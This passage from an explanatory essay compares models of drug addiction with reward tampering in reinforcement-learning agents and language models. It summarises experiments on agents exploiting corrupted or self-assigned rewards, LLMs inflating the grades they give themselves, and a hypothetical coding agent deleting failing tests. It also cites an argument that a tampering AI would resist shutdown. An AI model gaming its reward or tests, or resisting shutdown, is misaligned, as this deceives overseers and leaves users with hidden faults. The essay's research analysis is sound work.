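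Their prediction about prices differs from the one Redish attributes to them. A price rise may reduce demand for an addictive good only slightly at first, but the effect grows as the stock adjusts, and in the long run it tends to be larger than for ordinary goods.

The 1988 model has no random relapses. *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (Aissi, Ciotir and colleagues, 2026) adds them as sudden jumps in the stock, which can become larger and more frequent as the stock grows. The paper gives an exact solution only for simpler cases, such as a constant relapse risk with jumps proportional to the stock. In that case, the best plan is to consume a fixed share of the stock. With the parameters of the paper's plotted example, a planner who expects no relapses consumes 2.7% of the stock, while one who expects a relapse every 100 units of time on average, each raising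 the stock by half, consumes 2.2%.

Aissi and colleagues also conclude that a user whose consumption has a lower and an upper limit should always consume at one of those limits, which would explain binges. This conclusion appears to rest on a sign error. Their proof minimises an expression that the stated problem requires them to maximise, and the consumption level that maximises it can lie between the limits. They have not yet fitted the model to data.

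Economists have tested the original theory mostly on smokers, by asking whether a higher price next year reduces smoking this year. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi found those tests fragile. Legislatures enacted only eight of the 160 increases in US state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 a full year ahead, so smokers could hardly have known about the rest that early. Allowing each state its own trend also reversed the sign of the estimated effect of next year's price. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst applied the standard test to national consumption figures for milk, eggs and oranges, and it classified all three as rationally addictive.

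Gruber and Köszegi's own test is better. They found that smoking fell in the months after a state enacted a tax increase but before it took effect. This rules out the idea that smokers ignore the future entirely. But it does not show that smokers stick to their plans, and they could not distinguish Becker and Murphy's model from a version in which people intend to quit and then do not.

### Discount curves that cross

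That second version depends on the shape of the discount curve. An exponential discounter values a reward A after a delay D at Ae^(−kD), where k is the discount rate, while a hyperbolic discounter values it at A/(1 + kD). The table applies both formulas to a choice between $500 and a later $1,000, described in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*. It uses a k of about 0.92 for the exponential discounter and 1.5 for the hyperbolic one, so that both value $1,000 in a year at $400 now.

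| Choice | Exponential value of $500 | Exponential value of $1,000 | Hyperbolic value of $500 | Hyperbolic value of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 now or $1,000 in a year | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| $500 in a year or $1,000 in two years | 200 | 160 | 200 | 250 |

Both people take the $500 when it is available immediately. When both payments are delayed by another year, the exponential discounter still prefers the $500, because the extra year multiplies both values by 0.4. The hyperbolic discounter prefers the $1,000, but switches to the $500 once that year has passed. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* notes that an exponential formula can reproduce this reversal only with a different discount rate for each reward.

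People sometimes reverse their preferences in this way. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes an experiment in which people chose healthy snacks more often when choosing for the following week than when the snacks were in front of them. The review also cites several later studies that challenge hyperbolic discounting as the explanation.

Steep discounting is weakly linked to addiction. Two meta-analyses summarised in *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* found steeper discounting among people with substance use problems, with small effects. *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* reports that steeper discounting very probably predicted more symptoms of substance use disorder a year later, also with a small effect. In *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance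 use disorder*, women with the disorder did not discount gains significantly more than controls did, and they gave delayed losses more weight. A theory in which users simply neglect later harm would predict that they give delayed losses less weight.

Standard reinforcement learning discounts future rewards exponentially, with a fixed factor γ, so its agents will not plan to avoid an exploit and then take it merely because it has come closer. But they can still discount a distant penalty enough to accept it. If an exploit gives a reward of 10 at once and a penalty of 20 later, it is worth taking when the penalty is at least 7 steps away for γ = 0.9, 69 steps away for γ = 0.99 and 693 steps away for γ = 0.999.

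### A drug in the game of Snake

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the first direct attempt to apply a model of addiction to wireheading. They trained Q-learning agents to play Snake, in which the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid. Eating a seed earns a reward and makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself. The modified game adds a "drug" fruit that immediately gives k times the reward of a seed but lengthens the snake by u cells, which makes the rest of the game harder.

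They define addiction as choosing the drug although it leads to a worse future than the seed does. If r is the reward for a seed, the agent prefers the drug when

(k − 1)r > γ[V(after seed) − V(after drug)]

They then look for a value of k large enough to guarantee this. At worst, the future after the drug is worth nothing. At best, the future after the seed is worth one seed for every free cell. An n × n board with a snake of initial length L₀ has n² − L₀ free cells, which gives the sufficient condition

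(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

A further condition, k/u < 1, makes the drug pay less than seeds for each cell of growth.

Behzadan and colleagues ran three experiments on an 8 × 8 board with γ = 0.9 and a starting length of 4. In the baseline, the drug gave no reward and did not lengthen the snake. The second experiment used k = 1.5 and u = 4, and the third used k = 6 and u = 8. The third experiment's values fail the first condition, although the paper says they satisfy both. The left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and the right side is 60. To satisfy the condition, the drug would have to give more than 55 times the reward of a seed. The further condition would then require it to lengthen the snake by more than 55 cells, so eating the drug once would nearly fill the board. The claim remains in a second version of the paper.

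Addiction is possible even when this sufficient condition is not met. The condition is very crude because it adds up all future seeds without discounting them. Two random cells on the board are about five steps apart. With γ = 0.9, eating a seed now and another every five steps forever is worth only 2.4 seeds, while a drug with k = 6 is worth 6. The agent learns from discounted reward, so it would do better to eat one drug and die immediately than to live on seeds alone. With γ = 0.99, a lifetime of seeds on this board would be worth about 19, so eating one drug and dying would be worse. The third experiment therefore does create an incentive to take the drug, which comes from heavy discounting.

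The results are hard to interpret. Behzadan and colleagues trained agents 20 times in each experiment, for up to 22,000 iterations, and tested them 100 times. The baseline agents scored highest. Agents in the other two experiments ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant, and Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents may have settled on a mediocre strategy because they explored too little. The lower scores could also have arisen because fruit that adds 4 or 8 cells makes the game harder for any player that eats it. No experiment tested this by including a drug that lengthened the snake without giving a reward.

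The mechanism also differs from Redish's, although the paper presents its analysis as an extension of the 2004 model. The drug gives a fixed reward, so it does not produce the non-compensable error in Redish's model. At most, the paper shows that an agent with a short horizon may accept a large immediate reward that lowers its total score.

### When only the corrupted reward is visible

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows why even a better learner generally can't work out that some of its rewards are false. In the paper's formal model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function converts it into the reward the agent observes. The measure of an agent's performance is its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the truth from the start.

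Suppose a house robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings could be correct in one possible world and inverted in another, where the kitchen is truly worth 1 and the shower 0. Because the robot observes the same thing in both worlds, it must behave the same way in both. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower, it earns x per step in the first world and 1 − x in the second, so it cannot guarantee more than half. The general theorem extends this argument to show that if any corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of every agent is at least half that of the worst agent.

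That theorem allows absurd kinds of corruption, so Everitt and colleagues also analyse a much easier setting. Only a few states may be corrupt, many states have high true rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises expected true reward and treats observations only as evidence about it. Both can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, which for n = 100 is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

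The second agent fails because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Whichever state it settles on, there is a possible world with identical observations in which that state is actually the worst and the one that looked worst is the best. Only two readings have to be false for this to happen. This is a worst-case result. An agent that starts with the correct assumption that very high readings are unreliable could do well in many worlds, but that assumption has to come from somewhere other than the reward.

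Everitt and colleagues placed agents in a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, and one goal tile truly worth 0.9. After a million steps, ordinary Q-learning agents had an average observed reward of 0.923 and an average true reward of 0.0085. They spent almost all their time on the corrupt tile, although its displayed reward was only 11% higher than the goal tile's. Adding more goal tiles did not help, because a reward maximiser compares only the best goal tile with the corrupt one.

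Everitt and colleagues also tested an agent that picks a tile at random from those above a reward threshold and stays there. With four goal tiles, its true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77. With one goal tile, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.38 across three thresholds, which is puzzling because all three admitted the same two tiles.

A more reliable remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. One state is enough if it is known to be safe. Otherwise, if at most q states give corrupt readings, the agent can learn the true reward by majority vote among readings from more than 2q other states. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

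### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that tampering earns more than doing the task under three assumptions: tampering yields the maximum reward of 1, the agent can tamper in every state, and no honest action yields more than some r below 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that always tampers earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly for one step and then behaves as well as possible earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r however patient the agent is, because tampering never reduces later rewards under these assumptions.

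They tested this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each model trained for 500 rounds on 100 examples under three conditions:

- **Control:** the reward was an external score of the answer.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade.
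- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade was the reward.

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from what the grade controlled.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between its grade and external score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.55 in the honest condition. On sentiment, the gap in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

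The gap on summaries may overstate how much the model inflated its grades. The external score, ROUGE, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, so a good summary in different words can score low. A model that fairly gives such a summary 0.7 would appear to be inflating its grade. Comparing the two conditions avoids most of this problem and suggests that control over the reward added about 0.37. The summaries were probably poor because the update reinforced the summary and the grade together, which made any summary followed by a high grade more likely, whether or not it was good.

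Africa and Ting made tampering as easy as possible, since the model only had to write a higher number. Their result confirms that a model trained with policy gradients will find and adopt such an exploit within a few hundred rounds, but it doesn't show how often a model will find one that takes several deliberate steps.

### Costs that fall outside the episode

Reinforcement learning usually proceeds in *episodes*, separate runs after which the environment resets. For a language model, an episode may be one answer or a long session with tools. In the group-based training described earlier, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so an early command that alters a test gets as much credit as the last line of the answer. This effectively sets γ to 1 within the episode, unlike the heavy discounting in the Snake experiments.

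Harm that occurs after the episode ends, however, has no weight at all. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test, receives full marks a minute later, and leaves a fault that a user discovers the following month. No value of the discount factor γ would make the agent account for the user's loss. For such harm, the agent resembles Becker and Murphy's limiting case of a consumer who ignores the future completely. Developers can change this only by making the score reflect the harm, for instance with hidden tests, a later review or a longer episode that includes the consequences.

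A penalty within an episode deters tampering only while the agent still has reward to lose. Suppose tampering gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while honest work gives 0.2 per step. If the episode has no fixed end, honest work is better for any γ above 0.8, and its discounted return at γ = 0.99 is 20. If the episode has a fixed length and there is no discounting, the agent does best by working honestly until the last step and then tampering. Becker and Murphy make a similar point about old people, who have reason to behave like impatient people because they have few years left. Many language models receive a single score at the end of each episode, so, like an agent at its last step, they have no later reward to lose by tampering.

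It is less clear whether Becker and Murphy's reinforcement condition holds. The reset wipes out any stock in the environment, so tampering in one episode does not make tampering more rewarding in the next. A stock could, however, build up within a long session. An agent that hard-codes the expected output of one test may find each later feature harder to build honestly, and past a certain point further shortcuts would be the easiest way to finish. That would reproduce the threshold, but it is a conjecture about long coding tasks that the smoking data cannot support.

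Unlike the learner in Everitt and colleagues' theorems, a language model is pretrained on a lot of text about software tests and cheating, so it may well be able to identify a false reward without using the reward channel. But the policy update uses only the recorded score. If the model samples the action of deleting a test and gets a high score, training reinforces that action even if the model can identify it as cheating.

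Africa and Ting assume that tampering earns more reward than honest work, and of their assumptions, this is the one most likely to vary between tasks. Suppose that, in a group of eight answers, one passes by tampering and seven are honest, with a score of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If honest answers pass 98% of the time, all seven pass in about 87% of groups. Every advantage in those groups is zero, so training doesn't reinforce the tampering. If honest answers pass 20% of the time, at least one of the seven fails in nearly every group, and training reinforces the tampering.

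## Rewards that relieve a need

In most reinforcement learning, a reward of 10 is worth 10 however many rewards the agent has already collected. An animal's need for food, though, shrinks as it eats. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning* accounts for this by rewarding an outcome according to how far it relieves a need. The same theory underlies a model of escalating cocaine use. A recent experiment found that agents could fail at their task by tampering with this kind of reward, even though the ceiling on total reward would seem to leave them little reason to tamper.

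### Why relief has a ceiling

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state as a list of quantities such as blood glucose and body temperature. Each has a *set point*, its ideal level. The *drive* D is a single number for how far the whole state is from its set points, and the reward is the amount of drive that an outcome removes:

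r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal needs only food, starts 10 units below its set point, and has a drive equal to that distance.

| Event | Drive before | Drive after | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal of 6 units | 10 | 4 | +6 | 6 |
| Hours without food | 4 | 7 | −3 | 3 |
| Meal of 7 units | 7 | 0 | +7 | 10 |
| Unneeded meal of 3 units | 0 | 3 | −3 | 7 |

The first two meals give a combined reward of 13, but getting hungrier between them subtracts 3 and overeating subtracts another 3. Each intermediate drive is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is always the starting drive minus the final drive. Getting hungry and then eating enough to return to the same drive therefore adds nothing to the total. Because drive cannot fall below zero, the total cannot exceed the starting drive of 10.

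If the agent discounts later rewards and its life has no fixed end, the total is the starting drive minus a weighted average of all later drives, with earlier moments weighted more heavily. The total therefore still can't exceed the starting drive. An agent that maximises discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the set point, which is Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem. Without discounting, only the final state would matter, and an agent could starve all day without losing any reward, provided it ate just before the end.

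The theory also covers learned tolerance. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, a cue preceded a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days as the animals learned to counteract it when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without the ethanol, and the learned response raised the animals' temperature above its set point.

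### A set point that cocaine raises

In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) assume that cocaine raises an internal variable that the animal tries to hold at a set point. They suspect that this variable reflects dopamine's effect on neurons in the nucleus accumbens. A dose taken when the variable is below its set point is rewarding because it brings relief. But each dose also raises the set point a little, and abstinence lowers it only slowly.

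Maintaining a higher level of cocaine takes more of the drug, because the body clears it faster when there is more of it. If a tenth disappears every minute, maintaining a level of 100 takes 10 units a minute, and maintaining 200 takes 20. Use escalates when the animal's set point rises more during a session than it can fall before the next one. In the simulations, 23 hours off the drug undo the effect of one hour of access, but 18 hours do not undo the effect of six.

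Rats show the same difference. With one hour of access a day, their intake stayed low and stable, while with six hours it rose to 200% above that level. Other experiments found a minimum session length below which intake does not escalate. In the model, this minimum is about three hours. The model also predicts that a rat whose intake has already escalated would keep taking the higher amount if its access were then set to three hours a day.

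The model also explains resistance to punishment without the runaway valuation of Redish's model. When experimenters paired cocaine with electric shocks, both groups of rats soon stopped pressing. After the shocks ended, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within one 45-minute session, whereas the one-hour rats were still below theirs three sessions later. In the simulation, both kinds of agent expect a shock, but those with a raised set point need the drug enough to risk an occasional press, and so they learn that the shocks have stopped.

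Keramati and colleagues reproduced all these patterns with one set of parameter values and tested two new predictions. The first is that animals with higher set points should start taking cocaine at smaller doses and reach higher maximum rates. Published data from 17 rats showed this relationship. The second prediction distinguishes the model from earlier homeostatic models, in which an animal takes a dose as soon as the drug level falls below a threshold. In the new model, the animal keeps the level oscillating around its set point, so it waits longer before taking a large dose. If the experimenter secretly reduces the dose, the next one falls short and the animal should take a quick burst of infusions to catch up. In 21 rats whose dose fell from 1 to 0.125 mg, the first two intervals between infusions were shorter than later ones.

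These results support the model better than the blocking experiments support Redish's, though much of the evidence comes from one laboratory, whose head is a co-author of the model. A more basic problem is that, under the model, an animal already at its set point would get no reward from its first dose. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine, so the model has to assume that most of them start with a deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that barren cages cause this deficit, but acknowledge that nobody can measure it except through the drug-taking it is supposed to explain. Researchers also have not found a fall in resting dopamine after escalation, which would be one simple biological basis for the raised set point.

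The model makes a discouraging prediction about treatment. If pressing the lever no longer brings cocaine, the simulated agents stop pressing, but their set point is still high after ten days. When the drug becomes available again, they return to their escalated intake within one six-hour session.

### A threshold that devalues everything else

In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction*, Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues raise the standard by which the learner judges every reward. For an ordinary reward, the prediction error is

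δ = r + V(next state) − V(current choice) − ρ

where the threshold ρ is the running average of past rewards plus a deviation κ. In a healthy learner κ is 0. Each dose of cocaine moves κ slightly towards a maximum, and each natural reward moves it slightly back. Cocaine also adds Redish's surge to the error, but ρ comes off after the floor, so a rising threshold can eventually cancel the surge.

The deviation, κ, changes very slowly. With the paper's settings, it reaches about 0.9 after 2,000 doses and then takes about 2,300 natural rewards to halve. In the meantime, everything else is less rewarding. If the average reward is 4, a reward of 5 exceeds the healthy learner's threshold by 1, but the long-term user's by only 0.1.

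The model also subtracts the threshold, ρ, for each step of waiting, so long-term users become impatient. In the simulated choice between a reward of 1 after one step and 15 after seven, the larger reward is worth the six extra steps only if ρ is below 14/6, or about 2.33. An agent that always waits averages about 2.14 per step, so if ρ rises 0.2 above that average, the agent can switch to the smaller reward.

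The learner also becomes harder to deter with punishment, because the drug's value keeps growing for a long time before the threshold catches up. A shock that deters a new user then fails to deter an experienced one. Compulsive use appears only if the drug reward is large enough. The model has no variable for dose, and Dezfouli and colleagues say it cannot explain relapse after extinction.

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an unmet drug need can devalue other rewards too, because the drive combines all needs into one number. Suppose the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. If an animal lacks only 3 units of food, a full meal lowers its drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. If it also has an unmet drug need of 4, the same meal lowers its drive from 5 to 4, for a reward of only 1.

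Both models formalize an older idea about withdrawal. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes Solomon and Corbit's opponent-process theory, in which a pleasant *a-process* starts soon after the drug is taken and weakens with repeated use. An unpleasant *b-process* follows, which is slow to build up and slow to fade, and it grows with repeated use. Later versions add *allostasis*, in which the body stays stable by moving its set points instead of returning to the original ones. Dezfouli and colleagues' κ behaves much like the b-process, while in the set-point model a user feels a larger deficit whenever the drug wears off.

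Animal data support the idea that relief can replace pleasure as the motive for taking a drug. In *Motivating Effects of Negative-hedonic Valence Encoded in Engrams*, rats that were not dependent on alcohol experienced a positive state while drinking it. Dependent rats experienced a strongly negative state during withdrawal, and drinking reversed it. Withdrawal explains relapse less well the longer a person has been abstinent, because the set point and κ both recover with time.

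### The case for bounded rewards

A ceiling on total reward appears to address a central worry about tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI able to tamper could get the maximum reward at every step forever, which would give it a strong reason to stop people from shutting it down. The tamperer in Africa and Ting's proof, for instance, earns 100 in total when γ is 0.99, whereas a homeostatic agent with a starting drive of 0.75 can never earn more than 0.75 from relief, however long it tampers. Pihlakas and Pyykkö have proposed bounded, homeostatic objectives partly because such objectives reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

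The ceiling limits how much reward the agent can gain, but the agent can still lose a lot if it stops relieving its need. A rat can take cocaine all day without exceeding the ceiling, because each dose only recovers the reward it lost as the previous dose wore off. It keeps pressing the lever because its drive would rise if it stopped. The ceiling holds only if the reward function penalizes every increase in drive, including any caused by a moving set point. If developers reward relief but ignore the increases, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeatedly letting its needs grow and then relieving them.

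### A resettable need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used two small gridworlds to test whether the ceiling protects a standard learner. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The reward for success is at most 1 and is higher for faster solutions.

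Metoyer gave the agents three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need starts every episode at 0.5 and grows slightly at each step, up to 1. In DoorKey, a new view reduces the need to explore by 0.1, picking up an object reduces the need to grasp to zero, and changing the state of a door reduces the need to open to zero. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent receives any reduction in the drive as a reward, in addition to the task reward. In the tampering runs, an action that otherwise does nothing sets all three needs to zero, which is input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms.

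The proof of the ceiling uses the same cancellation as the food example. For any policy and any discount factor up to 1, the total reward from needs is 0.75 minus a weighted average of later drives. Resetting the needs sets one of those drives to zero, the lowest possible value, so it cannot raise the total above 0.75. A press at the start gives the full 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step, a second press ten steps later gives 0.012, which is exactly the reward lost to their growth since the first press.

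An agent that never solves the task therefore earns at most 0.75. Metoyer compared this with the returns from solutions in 200 layouts of each task. With the resetting action available, the best solution tried used it once or twice, completed the task, and returned at least 1.46 in every layout. In a simplified grid, tampering raised the best possible return by only 0.012 when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster.

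Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a learned value function as its baseline. Some runs also normalised the advantages within each small batch, much as GRPO does within a group of answers. A run counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with resetting | Solved without resetting |
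|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs when the resetting action was available and in 71 of 80 when it was not. With normalisation on, agents with no needs solved it in 11 of 20 runs, so agents that could reset a need did worse than agents without needs.

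This is a learning failure, because in DoorKey the agents collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from their needs but less than half the return of the best solutions. Metoyer's untested explanation is that almost any behaviour earns the relief. An agent acting at random would press about 91 times in 640 steps, which would keep its needs low, but it would rarely reach the goal. The frequent relief may then mask the occasional task reward when training normalises them together.

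Agents that often reset their needs may also have failed because they lost most of the reward that would have taught them to fetch the key and open the door. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.25 when the need to grasp is 0.5, but only 0.004 ten steps after a reset if needs grow slowly. This loss could explain the whole failure when normalisation was off, since agents without needs solved DoorKey in none of 20 runs. Something else must have interfered with learning when normalisation was on, because agents without needs then did much better than those that could reset them.

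### What a price on tampering did

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press in DoorKey, with slow-growing needs and normalisation on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1 per press. In the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, so the learner needed a penalty between 0.01, just below that threshold, and 0.1, about nine times as high. The frequency of pressing helps to explain the jump. At 0.1, the 91 presses of a random policy would incur a total penalty of 9.1, far more than the agent can gain from relief. At 0.01 the total would be 0.91, and the agents cut back to about 27 presses per episode, which reduced it to only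 0.27.

The penalty for pressing applied from the start of training, so this shows that it can prevent the failure but not whether it can correct an agent that has already settled into pressing. The penalty also requires the training program to detect every press, and developers who could detect real tampering that reliably could often block it instead.

### Failure without compulsion

The agents with the resetting action did not look addicted. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum for seven actions is 1.946, when all are equally likely. Median entropy in the four sets of DoorKey runs with resetting was between 1.84 and 1.94, so these agents were still acting almost at random. They pressed on 6–10% of steps when needs grew slowly and 19–27% when needs grew faster, compared with 14% for a uniformly random policy. With normalisation on, pressing peaked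 early in training and then declined, whereas drug use in addiction escalates.

The agents also did not usually give up a task they had learned. Nearly all reached the goal by chance at some point, but of the 77 runs that reached it and still ended in failure, only 7 (9%) had partly learned the task before getting worse. Metoyer had predicted at least 20%. This differs from addiction, in which a person neglects things they used to value, because most of these agents never learned to pursue the goal.

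Several other explanations failed Metoyer's preregistered tests. One was a *learning trap*, in which the agent commits to an easy reward before it has found a better one. Metoyer tested this on a different exploit, dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the need to grasp. If the trap explained this habit, agents that started in the goal room early in training should have developed it less often. Metoyer predicted that at most 4 of 20 would, but 10 did, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start. A formula for how tempting the exploit should be predicted that at most 2 of 10 agents would keep repeating it with a discount factor of 0.95, but 7 did, the same as before. The exploit did not persist in KeyCorridor.

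Metoyer tested one learning method, PPO, in two small tasks and did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to keep its policy random. A different setting might produce either more compulsive pressing or successful learning. The experiment shows that a ceiling on reward is not enough to protect a learner, but it provides no evidence of artificial addiction.

### Tolerance in a training program

Metoyer's needs grow at a fixed rate and return to 0.5 in every episode, so repeated pressing cannot raise a set point as cocaine does in the model. Some ordinary training methods do judge each reward against a standard that moves with past reward. *Reward Centering* (2024) recommends subtracting the running average reward from each new reward and shows that this can greatly improve learning in tasks that continue indefinitely. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*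 (2025) also found improvements in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 10 per step from an exploit until its average reward is also 10. The developers then remove the exploit, leaving only honest work, which earns 1 per step. The centred reward for honest work is −9 at first. If the average moves 1% of the way towards each new reward, this shortfall halves every 69 steps. For a while, the agent therefore registers honest work as a loss, much as someone in withdrawal finds ordinary pleasures disappointing.

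Centring lowers the score of every action equally, so it gives the agent no special reason to return to the exploit, whereas a raised set point makes the drug itself more rewarding. Centring could still cause something like the impatience in Dezfouli and colleagues' model if the agent can end an episode early, since each further step of work without the exploit would then count as a loss. But the average recovers as soon as rewards change, and centring adds nothing like κ, which grows with each use of the drug and outlasts the change in average reward.

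Dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread can devalue honest work more directly, by shrinking the differences between its rewards. If half of recent rewards were 0 and half were 100, the standard deviation is 50, and a difference of 1 between good and bad honest work shrinks to 0.02. The agent would learn the intended task slowly until the estimate came down. If the agent is rewarded for beating its previous best score, the damage could be permanent, because honest scores of 1 or 2 would get no reward after one tampered score of 100.

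GRPO calculates a new average and standard deviation for each prompt, so after an exploit disappears, later rewards aren't compared with an average it raised. Metoyer speculates that a score the model can assign itself might still compete with a rare task reward in GRPO training. Africa and Ting's experiment doesn't settle this, because their models' own grades, when they counted, were the only reward.

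## Habits that outlast the value of their outcome

The simulated users described so far keep taking a drug because they value it highly. In habit theories of addiction, by contrast, a long history of reward leaves behind a response that the situation alone triggers, so people may keep taking a drug they no longer value. If reward tampering could become this kind of habit, an agent would continue it after the developers had made it worthless.

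### The devaluation test

Drummond and Niv (2024) set out two rival theories of why a trained rat presses a lever for food. In Tolman's theory, the rat has learned what pressing leads to. In Thorndike's, reward has strengthened a link between the situation and the response, and this link contains no information about the food. Both theories predict that a rewarded rat will press, but Thorndike's predicts that it will keep pressing even after the food loses its value, whereas Tolman's predicts that it will press less.

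The *outcome-devaluation test* compares these predictions. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes a typical version. Hungry rats learn to press a lever that delivers a food pellet to a tray, and then to enter the tray and eat. The experimenters next make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill beforehand or by making the rats ill after they eat. They then give the rats the lever again and count the presses, but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to bad food. Unrewarded pressing declines in any rat, so the experimenters compare these rats with others whose food kept its value. The response counts as a *habit* if devaluation makes no difference to how much the rats press, and as *goal-directed* if they press less.

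After moderate training, rats pressed less for the devalued food, but after extensive training they pressed about as much as the controls. Long training did not always produce a habit, however. Rats that had learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another still cut back on whichever action led to the devalued food. Extensively trained rats also seem to enter the food tray less after devaluation, although the evidence for this is weaker.

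### Stored values and plans

Daw and colleagues explain these results with the two kinds of learner introduced earlier. The model-based learner stores a map of the task, in which pressing leads to a pellet in the tray, entering the tray leads to eating, and eating the pellet is worth 1. To evaluate a press, it follows this chain to the end. Once it has learned from illness that the pellet is worth 0, its next calculation gives the press a value of 0 too.

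The model-free learner stores one number for each action, its *cached value*, with no record of which food produced it. Training has brought the values of pressing the lever and entering the tray to 1. When the pellet makes the rat ill, the rat learns that eating it is bad. But it did not press the lever or enter the tray on that occasion, so neither action has a prediction error and both cached values stay at 1. They fall only if the rat goes through the whole sequence again and gets the bad food. The table shows how they would change with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting.

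| Trials with the bad food | Cached value of pressing | Cached value of entering the tray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

On the first trial, pressing the lever leads to a full tray, which still has a value of 1, so the error at the lever is 0. Entering the tray then leads to food worth 0, so the error there is −1. The value of pressing the lever starts to fall only on the second trial.

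Daw and colleagues propose that, in a rat with both learners, the more certain one controls each action. Each learner estimates a value and the variance of that estimate, and the rat acts on the estimate with the smaller variance. Suppose the planner's value for pressing is 0 with a variance of 0.02, and the cached value is 0.9 with a variance of 0.01. The rat then presses, although the planner's estimate correctly reflects that the food is worthless.

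Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than the cached values, because one new experience immediately changes every value the planner calculates from its map, whereas cached values pass the information back one step at a time. With more training, the cached values become as certain. The planner also makes small errors at each step of its calculation, which more experience does not remove, and reading a stored value avoids these errors. The cached values therefore take control of pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, while the planner keeps control of entering the tray, which is only one step away. The planner also keeps control when there are two actions and two foods, because the rat has less experience of each.

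This reproduces the main results, but Daw and colleagues did not try to fit exact response rates, and the results depend on how much noise they assume in planning. Studies of brain damage support the division into two systems more directly. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region linked to habits, still respond to devaluation after extensive training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, ignore it even after moderate training. The evidence that the brain compares the two systems' uncertainties is much weaker.

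In this theory, a habit is a sensible way to save effort, so explaining addiction requires a further assumption, such as that a drug distorts the stored values.

### A conflict between levels of control

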